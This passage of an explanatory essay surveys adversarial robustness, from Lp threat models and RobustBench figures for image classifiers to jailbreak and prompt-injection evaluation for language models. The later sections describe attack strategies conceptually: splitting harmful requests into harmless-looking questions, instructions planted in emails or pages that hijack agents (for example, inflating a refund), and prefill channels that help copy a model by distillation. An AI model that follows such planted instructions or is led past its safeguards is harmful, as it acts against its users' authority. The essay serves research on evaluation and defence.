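The gain did not hold up under stronger attacks. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps, whereas Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. The defended model's robust accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the undefended model also ended near zero. With a gain of at most 0.6 points and the same loss of clean accuracy, the break-even point rises from 7.1% to about 78%. Engstrom and colleagues tested the models released by Kannan and colleagues, who accepted the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 27.9% was therefore not directly refuted, but the released models gave outsiders no reason to believe it.

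### What failure within a budget implies

Lp budgets were not meant to describe real attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to score, since nobody needs to label altered pictures by hand if every picture close to a labelled one has the same label. The hope was that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but the best defences trained models against attacks within the budget, and their robustness did not extend to other threat models. Kannan and colleagues also called the budget a simplified task that suits benchmarks, and expected real attackers to do something else.

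Carlini and colleagues accept that the Lp threat model is "highly limited" and that robustness under it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under an Lp budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too.

This holds under two conditions. For each picture x, let B(x) be the set of inputs within the budget and A(x) the set that a real attacker could submit instead. If B(x) lies entirely within A(x), and the attacker knows enough to find the same adversarial examples, then the robust accuracies satisfy

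$$R_A \le R_B$$

Someone who uploads a banned picture as a file can set every pixel value and can make changes larger than the budget allows, so A(x) contains B(x). If this attacker also has a copy of the platform's detector, and the detector's robust accuracy under the budget is 40%, then its accuracy against this attacker is at most 40%.

When an attacker cannot set pixels directly, a model's failure against small pixel changes doesn't show that the attacker would succeed. A vandal who paints a stop sign controls the paint, but the pixel values that a car's camera records also depend on distance, angle and light. The vandal may be unable to change each value by a precise 8/255. Carlini and colleagues note that much research implicitly assumes direct control of the model's inputs, and that malware authors may find it hard to work out which features a detector measures.

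An attacker with limited knowledge may also be unable to exploit a weakness that exists. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban a user after the first prohibited upload. A weakness that takes hundreds of queries to find would then be of little use to an attacker who has neither the detector nor a good substitute for it.

Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers either present work on small perturbations as basic machine learning research or tie it to a real system. A security paper should explain where the attacker's starting point comes from and why any loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. They suggest testing for content-preserving attacks by reserving whole families of transformations only for evaluation, not training. They also urge designers to consider the rest of the system as well as the classifier. For example, a voice assistant that announces every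 command it receives makes hidden commands harder to exploit, even if its speech recognition is easy to fool.

### Benchmark results in 2026

The standard rules are still widely used. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) used the 8/255 perturbation limit to test a low-compute form of adversarial training and reached about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

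In April 2026, the leading model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for this budget had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the 2018 model of Madry and colleagues. Researchers have made real progress on the toy problem, but the leading model still fails on about one photograph in four when an attacker stays within the budget.

How much clean accuracy defended models lose depends heavily on which undefended models they are compared with. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from four RobustBench rankings with undefended ones. Compared with the best undefended model for each dataset, the average loss ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points across the rankings. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture, it ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points.

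These averages include many old and weak defences. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the average loss of clean accuracy relative to the best undefended model was 12.0 points, but only 5.9 for the ten most robust models. RobustBench's own undefended model has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, 1.1 points above the top-ranked robust model. That gap understates the accuracy lost to the defence, because the top-ranked model is a larger network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

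Bunzel also names a different leader, MeanSparse, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also counts an adaptive attack that lowers this to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse second. One of Bunzel's figure captions gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 budget, which contradicts both the leaderboard and the 75.28% in Bunzel's text.

Putting these accuracies into the break-even formula shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison. The calculation assumes that the undefended models have zero robust accuracy, as RobustBench measured for its own undefended models. The figures for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, come from a RobustBench ranking with the same perturbation budget.

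| Defended model | Undefended model | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | RobustBench's own | 7.64 | 44.04 | 14.8% |
| Leader, CIFAR-10 | RobustBench's own | 1.10 | 73.71 | 1.5% |
| Leader, CIFAR-10 | best known | 5.82 | 73.71 | 7.3% |
| Leader, CIFAR-100 | best known | 20.86 | 42.66 | 32.8% |

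A company that could deploy the best undefended CIFAR-100 model would benefit from the defence only if it expected attacks on at least about a third of its inputs.

Robustness under one norm still carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ ranking under several norms. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 points below their L∞ score on average across the norms, and 23.5 points below it under the worst norm. These figures are rough, because the paper mislabels some leaderboard entries and its abstract misdescribes the 23.5-point gap. It also cites a larger 2023 comparison by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the worst of these for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. The size of the drop in such tests depends partly on the budgets testers choose, since there is no fixed rule for matching an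 L1 or L2 budget to an L∞ budget of 8/255.

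## What can be specified when the target is a language model?

The perturbation budget for an image classifier has to be small because a large enough change to the picture can change the correct label. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier outputs "dog", the attack has failed because the classifier is correct.

Language models take in text and write text in reply, and their developers want some rules to hold whatever the input. Instructions for building explosives, for example, are unacceptable in reply to any prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break such a rule, and it has no original to stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe this as a shift from input-dependent to input-independent constraints. For a model f, the two requirements are:

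$$\text{classifier:}\quad f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

$$\text{language model:}\quad f(p) \notin H \ \text{ for every prompt } p$$

Here H is the set of forbidden outputs. The first requirement refers to an original picture x and its label y. The second refers to neither, so there is no original input from which to measure ε.

Some researchers think it is easier to make a model avoid certain outputs than to make it give the right answer to each input. Rando and colleagues reply that forbidden knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A model that refuses every request would also avoid the forbidden outputs, so testers have to measure usefulness too. No single test set measures this for a general-purpose model the way clean accuracy does for a classifier.

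### Goals that another model has to score

Harmful replies are harder to count than wrong labels because people disagree about which replies are harmful. It can also be unclear whether a test request asks for anything prohibited. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study. Complying with only one of them would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

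Early studies searched replies for set phrases. Most researchers now ask a second language model, called a judge, whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues object that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, and that attackers may be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing the harmful replies that the judge misses.

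*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with people on 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though its printed percentages are reversed. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found much better agreement, with their judge matching human labels on 92% of 2,000 replies. The samples probably explain part of the difference. Theirs was not restricted to replies that a judge had flagged, so it would have included plain refusals, which are easy to score. A judge can therefore agree with humans on most replies but still be unreliable on those that decide whether an attack worked.

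Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If an attack truly succeeds with probability α, the success rate that a tester should expect to measure is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

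### Any prompt, and sometimes a new model

The attacker may use any text, whether fluent or gibberish, but even this rule needs exceptions. For example, an attacker who pastes a harmful passage into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it gets a forbidden output but no new information. Rando and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which prompts count as valid attacks.

The freedom that helps attackers also makes robustness harder to test. Text is discrete, so gradients are a poor guide to which change to try next. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 evidence that people found better jailbreaks than automated searches did. A failed automated search is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image models.

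A standard check for faulty attacks on image classifiers also doesn't work for language models. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on language models already have no limit and still often fail unless people put in a lot of work. A tester therefore can't tell from a failure alone whether the attack was weak or the model was robust.

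Some threat models go further and let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless for an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can train it to be wrong. But a person who wants dangerous information from a language model doesn't care whether the altered model is still good at anything else. Developers who publish a model's parameters can't prevent such changes, so some researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards survive retraining. Rando and colleagues note that a tester must search over the parameters as well as the input, and that there are often about a thousand times as many parameters as input values.

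### Prompt injection has a clearer goal

Many language models now act as agents that read emails or web pages and use tools such as a payment system. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in those emails or pages to make the agent do something its user did not authorise. The input is still unbounded, but it is often easy to check whether the attacker achieved the goal.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates offices, banks and travel agencies. If the attacker's goal is to have money sent to a certain account, a short program checks the simulated bank's records after the run to see whether the money went there. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge partly because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

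Some unauthorised actions are harder to check. In an example from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a buyer in a dispute submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, but the shop's order record allows only $899.99. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, so only the amount is wrong. To call this an attack, a tester must first specify who has the authority to set the amount. Zhang and colleagues write this into the user's request in each of their 90 cases. The harm is in a structured value, such as an amount or access level, in 52 cases and in free text in the other 38. Where the text needs interpreting, a model judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question about it. People agreed with 97.2% of a sample of the automatic scores, whereas judges of general harmfulness are far less reliable under attack.

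A threat model can also limit the attacker without measuring any text. For example, an attacker who is a buyer in a marketplace can write only in places that buyers control, and knows how the marketplace works but not what the user will ask the agent to do. These limits describe a recognisable person, and Gilmer and colleagues found that work on images lacked such a description.

A defence's measured success also depends on the kind of text that testers consider. Most benchmarks test attacks on the agent's objective, and one defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of these attacks to 2.4%. Attacks meant to mislead the agent about the current facts still succeeded in 12.1% of cases.

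### Limits on text, queries and computation

Schwinn and colleagues describe an attacker's capabilities by knowledge, constraints on the input and computational effort. They propose simplifying the goal, for instance by testing only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only in response to one hidden input. Testers then know that a successful attack exists, so a search that fails must have been too weak.

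Boreiko and colleagues constrain the input by how unlikely its text is. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a collection of a trillion tokens. From the counts they estimated the probability P that one token follows another. The perplexity of a run of eight tokens is then

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Perplexity is low for common phrases and high for gibberish. The attacker must keep the attack text's perplexity below 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of natural text.

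The limit blocked nearly all the gibberish that the two strongest attacks produced, until Boreiko and colleagues adapted those attacks to it. The best attack then succeeded on an average of 82% of requests across ten models, compared with 89% without the limit. On Llama2-7b, an older Meta model, its success rate fell more, from 82% to 63%. A stricter limit that lets through 95% of natural text reduced its success rate on that model to about 25% in a test with 50 requests.

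A company could enforce this perplexity limit because it can compute the perplexity of any prompt it receives. An Lp budget is harder to enforce, since a photo-sharing site can't measure how far an upload is from an original it has never seen. But attackers have no reason to respect the perplexity limit where nobody enforces it, and enforcing it affects some languages much more than others. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their test requests, the filter rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German and 68.7% in Finnish.

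Limits on queries are easier to apply. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods under the same query limits. On one model, a method that plans its prompts with a second language model had a success rate of 60.5% after five queries, compared with 43.5% for a method that tries random variations. After 100 queries, the random method had the higher success rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%.

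Chouldechova and colleagues show how badly unequal limits can mislead. One published study credited its own method with 89% success and an older one with 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

More tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that repeated random variation benefits especially from such mistakes, so judge error may account for some of that method's late lead in the comparison by He and colleagues.

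Boreiko and colleagues also count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. But He and colleagues prefer to count queries, because outsiders can't know how much computation a closed model uses, and because a company can notice and ban someone who sends many hostile prompts. They record calls to the attacker's own helper model separately, since some methods save queries to the target by making many of these calls. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for each model and type of harm. Dollars are easy to understand, but the estimate depends partly on what the provider charges per query, so a price cut alone could make a model look less secure.

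### One defence with opposite verdicts

A study of distillation shows how much these choices matter. Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies want to stop rivals from copying their models this way. One defence, antidistillation sampling, changes how the stronger model chooses words so that its answers teach the student less. In its original evaluation, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% but also cut the stronger model's accuracy by 20%.

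*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by the number of queries, the number of different questions and the interface, meaning what the attacker can send to the model and what comes back. The paper retests the defence with the same models and 5,231 mathematics questions. The original test allowed one query per question. Even under that limit, the student recovered much of its lost accuracy after the attacker tidied up the collected answers, which takes no further queries.

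With twice as many queries, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three weakest of five defence settings. Libon and colleagues then added an input channel that lets a customer supply the beginning of the model's answer. With this channel and more queries, the student recovered almost fully at all five settings. Some providers offer the channel, but Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A company that deploys the defence because of the original result could therefore get almost no protection if its interface offers this channel, which the original test did not include.

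Libon and colleagues also suggest setting the attacker's query limit at least as high as the number of queries honest customers would need. The defence spoils some answers for these customers, who will ask again until they get a correct one. A stronger defence therefore gives the attacker more queries, and at the stronger settings the queries allowed by this rule were enough for a nearly complete recovery.

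### Real attackers or a formal sub-problem

Rando and colleagues also present the case against restoring limits. On this view, researchers could have invented toy problems for language models, such as a cap on how much of a sentence an attacker may change, but mostly chose to study realistic attackers, which made the work harder. An artificial cap would bring back the standard rules that Gilmer and colleagues criticised for matching no real attacker.

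Schwinn and colleagues take this objection to their own proposal seriously. They mention simple rewordings that defeated the safeguards of most leading models at the time. People found these by working on the real problem, after automated attacks had missed them. Simplified tests can also leave out protections that a real attacker often has to get past, such as filters on prompts and replies, and account monitoring.

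Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to do this research, and argue that researchers should state in each paper which one applies. A paper about real security can show an attack without precisely defining harm, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. A paper aimed at scientific understanding should choose a formal sub-problem on which others can measure progress. By that standard, the perplexity limit is mainly a tool for comparing attacks, and the example of the buyer who inflates a refund belongs in a study of real security.

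A model that fails under a perplexity limit also fails without one, under the same conditions as for an Lp budget. A successful defense against limited attacks is harder to extend to unlimited ones. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones. That is a good reason to start with limited problems, but their solutions may not transfer, and those found for Lp budgets mostly did not.
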